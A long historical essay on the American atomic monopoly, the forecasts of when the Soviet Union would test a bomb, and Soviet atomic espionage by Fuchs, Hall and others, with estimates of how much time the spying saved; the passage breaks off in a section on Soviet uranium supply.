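# The Manhattan Project and Soviet atomic espionage as evidence on secret technological leads

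## How long the American monopoly lasted and how long it was expected to last

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States, working with Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs. It tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and within four weeks American aircraft had dropped two more on Japan. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, tested its own first bomb on 29 August 1949. Between those two dates, only the United States could make atomic bombs, and historians call this period the atomic monopoly. They still argue over how much the spies mattered and whether the United States gained anything from its head start. People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence now study the case too, because it is a well-documented example of a government trying to keep a decisive technology to itself while a rival worked to catch up.

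### What a bomb needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei. When enough fissile material is close together (a critical mass), each split sets off more than one other and the reaction grows explosively. In practice, the fissile material is uranium-235 or plutonium-239.

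Uranium-235 and plutonium are both hard to get. Toby Ord explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate the two. Engineers instead have to exploit the tiny difference in their weight, over and over, to raise the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment. The alternative is to make plutonium in a reactor, where a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium converts some of the uranium-238. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. According to Ord, the American uranium-235 effort cost about three times as much as the plutonium effort and yielded fewer bombs.

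Plutonium was cheaper to produce than uranium-235 but harder to make into a bomb. A uranium-235 bomb can work by firing one piece into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor contains traces of plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons. In a gun, these would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. So Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, used implosion, in which shaped explosives around a plutonium core squeezed it inward until it became critical fast enough to explode. Ord doubts that the laboratory would have managed this in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

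Design was nevertheless a small part of the budget. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the enrichment plants, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford in Washington state, the site of the plutonium reactors, cost $390 million. Together they accounted for about 84 per cent of the total. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, cost $74 million, or less than 4 per cent.

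The workforce was similarly distributed. Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that the number of contractor employees peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand at Los Alamos. Turnover was high (a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month), and he estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. Even so, the project accounted for a little under 1 per cent of US war spending.

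### From one test to the other

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and physicists everywhere knew of it within weeks. Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard alerted President Roosevelt in August 1939, but for three years the American effort was badly run by a committee with little money. A British scientific panel spurred the Americans on in July 1941 by concluding that twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Roosevelt approved further work that October, and in September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the project, which now had top priority.

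Stalin signed an order for a Soviet study of the bomb that same month, September 1942. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes the programme's history in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The work, led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, remained a small laboratory project until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin turned it into a crash programme. An experimental reactor ran in December 1946, and the first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, exploded in Kazakhstan in August 1949.

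The monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, measured from the first American test to the first Soviet one. But a lead is the time between two projects reaching the same capability, and testing a bomb is only one of several capabilities.

A declassified table from the US Department of Energy lists the American stockpile as 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. Another count gives 298 for the end of 1950, when the Soviet Union had five. The United States had passed five during 1946, so its lead in reaching that number was between four and five years, similar to the gap between the two countries' first tests. But the test dates don't show the difference in stockpiles, which was still about sixty to one at the end of 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

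The American lead was longer when measured by the ability to deliver atomic bombs. American bombers had used them in August 1945. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the Soviet test for the National Security Archive, writes that the Soviet Union could have delivered no more than a few bombs at the end of 1951 and began mass-producing them only in 1953. By this measure, the United States led by roughly six years. In October 1949, US Air Force planners assumed that Soviet bombers could hit the American Northwest and return, but would have to fly one-way missions against most targets farther east.

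The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its monopoly. In early 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and it did not reach fifty bombs until 1948.

### The forecasts

During those years, American officials and scientists tried to guess when the monopoly would end. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects their guesses, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Donald Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates, including the earliest and the last in this table.

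| Date | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | Three years for the science and five for the industry with a major effort; seven to ten years at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 years |
| October 1945 | Szilard, to the House | Perhaps 6 years |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years if in complete secrecy, more likely 20 |
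| 1946 | Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | 5 years, so about 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA analysts | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| April 1948 | J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | Not "for a long time to come" |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | 1952 at the earliest, and perhaps not before 1970 |
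| September 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 probably |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA analysts | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 probably |

Nearly all of these forecasts were too long. When Oppenheimer heard his own read at his security hearing in 1954, he said, "This was a bad guess." A few people came closer. American scientists quoted in Time's *International Heads Up* after the war thought other countries would need two to five years, a range that includes the right answer. Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed "perhaps two years" in December 1945, then changed his estimate to five a few months later.

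Oddly, as CIA analysts continued to study when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, their projections became, in Steury's phrase, "more precise but less accurate". The last one before the test came out five days beforehand. Burr found a later paper, dated 20 September 1949, which repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union had tested RDS-1 three weeks earlier, and an American weather plane had already collected its radioactive debris over the North Pacific. President Truman told the public about the test three days after the date on that paper.

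The Soviets were too optimistic about their own schedule. Holloway recounts that Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, had to write to Stalin that they could not meet the date. The first Soviet test came about two years late, though still years earlier than Washington had expected.

### Why the guesses ran long

Gordin observes that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly and were further from the truth. His main example is Groves, who knew how enormous the industrial side of the work had been and that an Anglo-American trust had quietly secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Both obstacles did hold the Soviet programme back, but Groves wrongly judged the Soviet economy by what it could manage under ordinary conditions.

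Few of the American forecasters had allowed for the possibility that Stalin would put the bomb ahead of everything a ruined civilian economy needed. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Official Soviet figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

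The physicists' predictions were closer, but Gordin gives them limited credit. They had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and rated them highly, and they tended to think that the physics was the secret, though it was easier than the industrial work. They underestimated the industrial problem but also overlooked Stalin's ability to force a way through it, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

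It is harder to say how far secret knowledge itself misled people. Compton's earliest date, 1952, matched that of the journalist William Laurence. According to Steury, many of the CIA's analysts had come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, yet they ended up near the outsiders' five years. Groves's estimate of September 1945 is not so bad if the scientific and industrial work could run side by side, since a major effort would then have taken about five years. With a dozen or so forecasts, the pattern is only suggestive.

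Gordin's other points do not depend on it. One is that the starting point of the "five years" kept moving. People predicted five years in 1945 and were still predicting it in 1947 and 1949, so it came to mean five years from the time of speaking. The CIA's estimate of September 1948 included a date for each meaning, since mid-1950 is about five years after Hiroshima and mid-1953 is about five years after the estimate.

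Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb." Some may have meant the basic knowledge or a working reactor, others a first test, a stockpile, or a force that could reach American cities. The vagueness mattered because the actual lead differed by about two years depending on whether it was measured by first tests or by deliverable weapons. It also made forecasters seem to agree when they had reached the same number by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning. Gordin sees a similar lack of definition in forecasts of artificial general intelligence.

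Steury also faults the CIA's analysts for using the American project as their timetable without properly allowing for espionage, captured German scientists, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. The analysts also had a good clue. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, revealed that the plant was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no use except in making uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that it could support up to 60 tons of metal a month. They set the figure aside because prewar geological surveys implied that the Soviet Union did not have the ore.

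Historians disagree about what caused the intelligence failure. Vince Houghton, in *The Nuclear Spies*, blames the postwar break-up of the centralised atomic intelligence service that Groves had run against Germany. Timothy McDonnell (2020), in *Spying on the Nazi and Soviet Bombs*, is unconvinced. He points out that Americans could be confident Germany had no bomb only after their armies had reached its laboratories and scientists, and that such access was impossible in Stalin's Soviet Union. McDonnell is surely right about how much access mattered, but Bitterfeld shows that the CIA could also misjudge evidence it already had.

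### What the monopoly bought

According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage from being the only leader with the bomb and did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react. His secretary of state, James Byrnes, also thought he could use the bomb to pressure Moscow, but the two men gained little from it.

The main diplomatic attempt was a plan for international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, produced by a committee under Dean Acheson in March 1946, proposed that an international agency own all fissile material from the mine onwards. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added stricter terms. Violators would face certain punishment, no country could use its Security Council veto in atomic matters, and the United States would give up its bombs only once controls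 over everyone else were working. The Soviet government rejected this and proposed immediate nuclear disarmament, which would have required only the United States to give anything up. Talks continued until 1948 without result, and some historians doubt that Baruch's offer was sincere.

According to Holloway, Stalin's priorities were to get a bomb as fast as possible and, until he had one, to keep the Americans from gaining any diplomatic advantage from theirs. That meant never looking intimidated. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. In November 1947, almost two years before RDS-1, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the bomb had long since stopped being a secret. Then in June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western-held sectors of Berlin, when the United States had somewhere between 13 and 50 bombs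 and the Soviet Union had none. Historians at the Office of the Secretary of Defense judge that the crisis nearly led to a military showdown. Holloway thinks Stalin was willing to raise tension because he did not expect war, and notes that the blockade hurt him badly by helping to bring about NATO.

One can argue from this that Washington wasted its lead. Apart from arranging the United Nations talks, the two governments did not discuss the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. Holloway believes that Truman should at least have told Stalin plainly about the weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. He thinks this might have prevented some of the distrust that followed, although he doubts that Stalin would have stopped wanting his own bomb. The United States also did not hurry to build an arsenal that might have made its lead useful.

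The opposite view is that the monopoly gave the United States little leverage to waste. Stalin could see that the country was demobilising and that its public had no appetite for another war, so a nuclear threat over Poland or Berlin would not have been very believable. The bombs were in civilian hands, and a book extract in CrimeReads describes the American armed forces still pressing for custody during the war scare of March 1948. This view seems the stronger one on whether the monopoly could have forced concessions. Truman had only a few dozen bombs and was unlikely to carry out a threat to use them, so Stalin had no pressing reason to yield.

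The American monopoly may have restrained Stalin while it lasted. Burr reports that possessing the bomb emboldened him to support Kim Il-Sung's plan to invade South Korea, which Stalin had approved by the summer of 1950. But the communist victory in China in October 1949 had also raised his confidence, and the two causes are hard to separate.

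## What Fuchs, Hall and the other spies passed to Moscow

For the first years of the war, Moscow learned more about the atomic bomb from Britain than from the United States, although the most famous atomic spies worked at Los Alamos. Two rival Soviet services did the spying, military intelligence (the GRU) and the foreign arm of the secret police, which kept changing its name and which historians usually call the KGB. Some of what they collected only confirmed what Soviet physicists already believed, and some was entirely new to them.

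### That a bomb was possible

The British panel that spurred the Americans on in July 1941 was code-named MAUD. Its papers went to Lord Hankey, the minister overseeing the British atomic work. Hankey's private secretary, John Cairncross, had been a Soviet spy since the mid-1930s. According to Ord, Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, so the Soviets had it at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier.

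The MAUD report gave Soviet physicists something they lacked, evidence that a bomb was practical enough to be worth pursuing while the German army was advancing on Moscow. They did not need the report for its theory, because they had already worked out that a uranium bomb requires fast neutrons, a point the American project missed for two years. The report's figures were far too optimistic. It estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

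Late in 1941 a second report came from New York, as the historian John Earl Haynes recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*. A physicist at Columbia University gossiped to a friend, a communist doctor, that the chemist Harold Urey was about to visit London to discuss an explosive of enormous power. The doctor told the KGB. Its New York officers did not understand the report but passed it on, and Cairncross confirmed the visit. A few months later Moscow made the uranium bomb a leading priority for its American spies.

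According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria thought the reports were probably meant to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Cairncross's material and a source inside the British project gradually reduced his doubts. But he still warned the scientists, after Stalin had approved a study of the bomb in 1942, that if the material turned out to be a deception, "down you all go into the cellars!"

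### The plutonium route

At the start of 1943, Soviet physicists were struggling to enrich uranium. According to a status report in the Wilson Center's archive, Kurchatov's new laboratory had until 1 March to separate enough uranium-235 for physical research, but would miss the deadline. It had only a draft design for one of its two methods.

That March, Kurchatov read intelligence that offered a way around the problem. According to Ord, its two main points were that a reactor could run on natural, unenriched uranium and that it would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Kurchatov told his superiors that plutonium opened a new direction for the whole project, one Soviet physicists had not been working on.

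It is not certain who supplied this. Ord tentatively suggests Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British project. The Soviets had other sources in Britain. Brown's *The Viennese Connection* identifies one as Engelbert Broda, an Austrian communist whose spying became known only when the British government released its files.

By September 1944, Kurchatov had reviewed about 3,000 pages of stolen documents. In a message to Beria that month, published as *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, he wrote that scientists and engineers abroad were working on a scale never before seen, while the Soviet position "remains completely unsatisfactory". He asked for an effort worthy of a great state but did not get one until after Hiroshima. The Soviet leadership therefore had good information about the bomb for almost a year without acting on it urgently.

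### Enrichment methods and plants

The Americans had tried several ways of enriching uranium, and the Soviets wanted to know which worked. One was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter uranium-235 through slightly faster. Fuchs worked on this in New York from the end of 1943. According to Alan Carr's *Oscar Seborer* (2020), Fuchs developed the theory of the diffusion plant's control system as a consultant to Kellex, the company designing the plant. From February 1944 he passed what he knew to Harry Gold, an American chemist who acted as the KGB's courier.

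Another spy, the civil engineer Russell McNutt, worked in Kellex's design office. He had taken the job at the urging of Julius Rosenberg, who ran a large industrial espionage network in New York. McNutt supplied designs for the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The KGB wanted him to move there, where he could have seen more, but Haynes recounts that he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and did not want to live in Oak Ridge.

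Two spies at Los Alamos passed more information to Moscow in the spring of 1945. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on decrypted Soviet cables, Fuchs provided data on electromagnetic separation, the subject of an April cable, and the young physicist Theodore Hall provided information on separation methods, the subject of a May cable. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, provided data on the reactor at Chalk River and tiny samples of enriched uranium.

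Haynes thinks this kind of practical knowledge was the most valuable thing the spies provided, because the Soviets had plenty of good theorists but needed to know which methods wouldn't work. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, accepts that the Soviets had some stolen information about making fissile material, but says they had to work out most of the process themselves. The two views are compatible, because someone can know that a diffusion plant works and still be far from able to build one.

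### The plutonium bomb

Plutonium's spontaneous fission produces stray neutrons that rule out using it in a gun-type bomb. Soviet physicists who took the plutonium route would eventually have discovered this themselves, but Fuchs later confessed that in February 1945 he had described both the problem and its solution, implosion, to Gold. On 10 April Moscow cabled New York that Fuchs's information was "of great value", mentioning in particular the details of the explosive method.

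Hall had offered his services the previous October. Ord writes that Hall gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb that month, which is probably too early. A KGB cable from November describes only a report about the laboratory and the names of its key people, and in Ord's own chronology Moscow first heard of implosion in March 1945. In September, David Greenglass, an army machinist who made models of the explosive lenses, described the lenses and the initiator, a small neutron source that starts the chain reaction. Ord dates Fuchs's very detailed account of the whole bomb to October.

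The Soviets received the implosion design from two different spies before copying it for RDS-1. A single source could have been mistaken, boastful or under FBI control, and a second account let the scientists look for contradictions. They had good reason to worry about bad information, because Beria had already threatened them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the project's leaders expected to be executed if the first test failed. Haynes adds that the KGB had an ideal combination at Los Alamos: a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist, each seeing the bomb from a different angle.

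According to one postwar Soviet estimate, the spies passed about 10,000 typewritten pages to Moscow, enough to include designs for machinery as well as general ideas.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, a Communist Party activist in Germany, fled to Britain in 1933 and studied at Bristol and Edinburgh. He joined the British bomb project in Birmingham in 1941 with a security clearance, and became a British citizen. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* puts his offer to the Soviets in 1942. In his confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he at first intended only to tell them that work on the bomb was going on. He soon went much further, and by the time he left Britain he had given the GRU calculations on fission and on building a uranium bomb.

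When Fuchs went to New York, the GRU handed him over to the KGB with instructions for meeting his new contact, Gold. Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and Gold was to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers complained that they could not think of a dumber arrangement, but it worked. The KGB then lost contact with Fuchs for months when he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Gold had missed some meetings through overwork, and Fuchs did not know whom to contact. They got back in touch through Fuchs's sister, and Gold began travelling to New Mexico.

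Few people at Los Alamos were better placed than Fuchs to pass on its secrets. Carr points out that he belonged to the scientific staff, attended meetings across divisions and wrote reports with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work. Fuchs understood both the physics of implosion and the production of fissile material, a rare combination even among senior researchers. Carr considers him the most damaging of the spies. Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet bomb scientist, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

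After the war Fuchs returned to Britain, where he headed theoretical physics at the Harwell atomic laboratory and continued to spy until early 1949. By then American codebreakers on the Venona project had begun to read wartime cables between Moscow and its stations in the United States. Some cables mentioned a source, code-named Rest and later Charles, who had worked in New York and then at Los Alamos. Very few senior scientists fitted this description, and in 1949 investigators settled on Fuchs.

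The authorities could not use the decrypts against Fuchs in court without revealing Venona, and The National Archives notes that the British investigation itself found no evidence of espionage. So William Skardon of MI5, the British security service, had to get him to confess. Skardon interviewed him repeatedly and let him believe he might keep his job at Harwell. Fuchs denied everything at first, then confessed in January 1950. Police arrested him in February. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020) records that a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March.

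Fuchs's confession also exposed other spies because the KGB had made a mistake in 1945, when it sent Gold to collect material from Greenglass on the same trip as a meeting with Fuchs. Fuchs's description led the FBI to Gold, who broke down after agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. Gold led them to Greenglass, and Greenglass named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Hall used a different courier and never faced charges.

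### How firm the evidence is

Besides confessions and the Venona cables, historians have the notebooks of Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who copied extracts from the service's files. They have no comparable source for the GRU. The Venona cables contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person, so the list of known spies may be incomplete.

| Spy | Position | What he passed | Evidence |
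|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Enrichment methods and implosion | Strong: a decrypted cable names him, KGB files agree, and he came close to admitting it in 1997 |
| Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Explosive lenses and initiator | Strong: he confessed and went to prison |
| McNutt | Engineer at Kellex, New York | Designs for the Oak Ridge plant | Strong: KGB files |
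| Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Reactor data and uranium samples | Strong: a Soviet defector's documents exposed him, and a British court convicted him in 1946 |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician, Oak Ridge and Ohio | Possibly details of initiators | Good that he was a GRU agent, weak on what he passed |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Los Alamos | Unknown | Good that he spied, almost nothing on what he passed |

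Seborer's spying became known only recently. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, matched a KGB reference to a Los Alamos source called Godsend with remarks a communist lawyer made to an FBI informant. The lawyer wrote that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the ‘A’ bomb". But the KGB wrote in a 1947 message that it had hardly used Seborer's group, and the two statements are hard to reconcile unless he had worked earlier for the GRU. When the New York Times suggested in 2020 that he had known more than the other three Los Alamos spies, Carr checked the laboratory's records and disagreed. Seborer would have known about the detonating circuit and a few other components, and there is no record of what he stole.

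Another supposed spy, "Perseus", almost certainly never existed. KGB officers described him in the early 1990s as a physicist who had penetrated the project and escaped detection. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not yet been publicly exposed. Ord includes Perseus in his list and credits him with 237 summaries of American research papers in the spring of 1943. The papers may be real, but someone else must have supplied them.

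### Why security failed

Wellerstein points out that American security officers did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos during the war. The officers nonetheless believed they had succeeded in protecting the project's secrets. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the project's internal history, written in 1944, which concluded that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information.

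The FBI and the Army did stop people elsewhere. At Berkeley, the physicist Joseph Weinberg offered his help to a local communist organiser whose house the FBI had bugged. At Chicago, the chemist Clarence Hiskey met a GRU officer whom FBI agents were already following, and the Army called him up and posted him to rural Canada. The project dismissed another Berkeley chemist, Martin Kamen, after agents watched him have lunch with a Soviet diplomat. In all three cases, the FBI or the Army was already watching at least one of the two people who met, whereas nobody was watching the couriers who dealt with Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass.

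Background checks might have caught some of the spies, but rejecting everyone with communist connections would also have excluded many loyal scientists the project needed. Most of the spies believed in the Soviet cause, and several had volunteered, so there was no bribe or blackmail to detect. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how Groves cleared Oppenheimer in July 1943 despite his communist associations, because he considered him essential. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," Groves wrote later. Compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what their own job required, limited what a technician such as Seborer could learn, but it restricted Fuchs much less because his job required him to know a great deal.

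The security services were also divided. The Army did not at first tell the FBI about the project, and neither agency knew that the other was following Kamen. Haynes says that their two surveillance teams tried to enter the restaurant through the same door at the same time. (The Soviets had similar trouble. The KGB spent years courting Hiskey without knowing that he already worked for the GRU.)

Above all, security efforts were directed at other threats. Haynes ranks the Soviet Union fourth among the FBI's and the Army's targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. Much of the remaining effort went into investigating careless talk. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports over 1,500 investigations of leaks, compared with about 100 of suspected espionage. Agents even traced several sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a Bible college pamphlet, which turned out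 to be harmless. The project also deliberately told Congress very little. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies. They certainly wanted to avoid oversight, but Fuchs would probably have been no easier to catch if Congress had known more.

### What the United States gave away

The Manhattan Project's existence stayed hidden from most Americans and, as far as anyone knows, from German spies. Moscow had learned of the British and American work by the end of 1941, partly through gossip, but learning how to build the bomb required years of reports from people inside.

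When the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, it revealed that an atomic bomb would work. Ord argues that this mattered because a government deciding whether to build one no longer risked spending a fortune and ending up with nothing. After the war, scientists who opposed tighter secrecy often said that this had been the only real secret. Wellerstein thinks they were right if the purpose of secrecy was to keep a permanent monopoly. But Groves and the better-informed generals wanted only to make a rival spend more time and money rediscovering industrial know-how, and for that purpose there was still plenty to hide.

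Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production. It left out implosion and other technical details. Groves expected thousands of former employees to start talking, and he wanted to make clear what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for revealing. Officials also believed that the public had a right to know about the bomb, and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the information in the report anyway.

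Ord thinks the Smyth Report was of little use to the Soviets, since they already knew much of it and could use it mainly to check their spies' work. Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, rates it higher, as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the Soviet project. Gordin's view seems the better one, because the report was public and the programme could not have circulated stolen papers that widely without endangering its sources.

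Its first version also accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to keep this secret and removed the sentence from the next version. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two versions line by line over the following months, noticed the missing sentence, and realised that the problem was important.

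## How much time espionage saved the Soviet Union

Nearly everyone who has estimated how much time spying saved thinks it brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one to three years. Their reasons differ more than their estimates do, and all the estimates rest on informed judgement rather than calculation.

### The estimates

In November 1950, nine months after Fuchs's arrest, Gordon Dean said that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Dean chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the American bomb programme. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reports his remark that about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it", but it gives no calculation behind his estimate.

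Five months later, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. During the war the Americans had built three enrichment plants for three different processes, because nobody knew which would work best. Gaseous diffusion turned out to be far superior, and Fuchs had worked on it, so the Soviets could skip the costly mistakes. The committee's staff also thought the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945.

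This argument is good for the Soviet programme as a whole but weaker for the first bomb, which used plutonium. The Soviets also pursued every route to fissile material at once, much as the Americans had. The committee left Hall out of its four betrayers but included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, while admitting that he might have passed on nothing before he left.

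Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic and hydrogen bombs, puts the saving at about two years. Ord gives the usual range as one to two years and explains that Rhodes's figure rests mainly on the plutonium route. Kurchatov learned of this route from intelligence in March 1943. Without spies, he would have had to wait for the Smyth Report in August 1945, 29 months later. Rhodes must therefore believe that learning of it early brought the Soviet bomb forward by most of those 29 months.

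Holloway's estimate is slightly longer. In a passage from *Stalin and the Bomb* quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he writes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved two or three years. He bases this on the quality of Soviet science. Before the German invasion in June 1941, Khariton and another physicist, Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Physicists that good could have built a bomb without the spies' help, and they were also able to make full use of the intelligence they received.

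Khariton, who became scientific director of the Soviet weapons laboratory, gave an estimate as high as any Western one. At 89, he told the journalist Andrew Higgins that the stolen plans had brought the test forward "by two or three years" (*Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*).

That makes it hard to accept, at least in his case, the complaint by Mark Kramer, the director of Cold War studies at Harvard, that espionage had helped Soviet weapons scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge". Kramer, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, gave the same reason as the Joint Committee, that the spies had steered the scientists away from false leads.

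Former KGB officers had begun to say that spies deserved the credit for the bomb. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected this, and *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) describes a lecture in which the two men pointed to the nuclear physics done in the Soviet Union before 1941. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, calls the dispute bitter and thinks the underlying question was whether Russia could ever do more than borrow from the West. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. But Khariton's two positions are consistent, because stolen plans can save two years and still leave nearly all the work to the people who receive them.

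Gordin is the main doubter. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he points out how laboriously the Soviets checked and adapted the stolen data, and leaves open whether they saved any time. But he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Wellerstein also thinks the time saved is hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid all the work independently.

### Copying the bomb and checking the copy

When sketches of the American bomb reached Khariton in the summer of 1945, he and his colleagues were already working on their own design, and they argued over whether to drop it. After Hiroshima they chose the American design, because it was now known to work and relations with Washington were getting worse. Stalin thought that following the American path would be fastest and most reliable. Pyotr Kapitsa, probably the most eminent Soviet physicist, wrote to him in November 1945 that the American way was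 long and expensive and that the country should find its own. Kapitsa was out of the project by mid-1946.

Copying the American design took a great deal of work. The stolen sketches did not include all the calculations, and Khariton's group redid every calculation in case the material was disinformation. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin said that Beria and Kurchatov gave access only to the heads of very large laboratories and their deputies, who had to sign a pledge not to share what they read.

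Kurchatov kept stolen papers in his desk drawer and passed on their contents as his own suggestions, which earned him a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that many of the scientists believed another group must be working on the same problems. They learned about the espionage only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, and some were upset that they had not done it all themselves. Kramer's complaint may apply more to these scientists than to Khariton, though they had understated the spies' help because they did not know about it.

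Gordin reasonably asks how espionage could have saved time if people who did not know the answer had to derive it again. Most likely, it let them skip some work entirely. In a letter quoted in the Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Kurchatov told a superior that espionage had let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". A team that repeats a successful calculation still avoids the unsuccessful ones that came before it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly assumes that checking a design is easier than inventing one, which seems right for the plutonium bomb.

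Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, but those ideas were wrong. Holloway writes that Soviet physicists kept trying to make a design of this kind work until early 1954. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, came from an idea of Andrei Sakharov's. Stolen plans save time only when the people who drew them up have found a design that works, as the Americans had for the plutonium bomb by July 1945.

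### Uranium, plutonium and the binding constraint

Saving effort on the design would bring the test forward only if design work was delaying it. For much of the programme, the Soviets were short of something more basic than a design.

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that could not supply much. It did not find large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains along the southern edge of its zone in Germany, until 1946. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory that was due to pass to the Soviets, and Groves had arranged the bombing of the German plant that made uranium metal.

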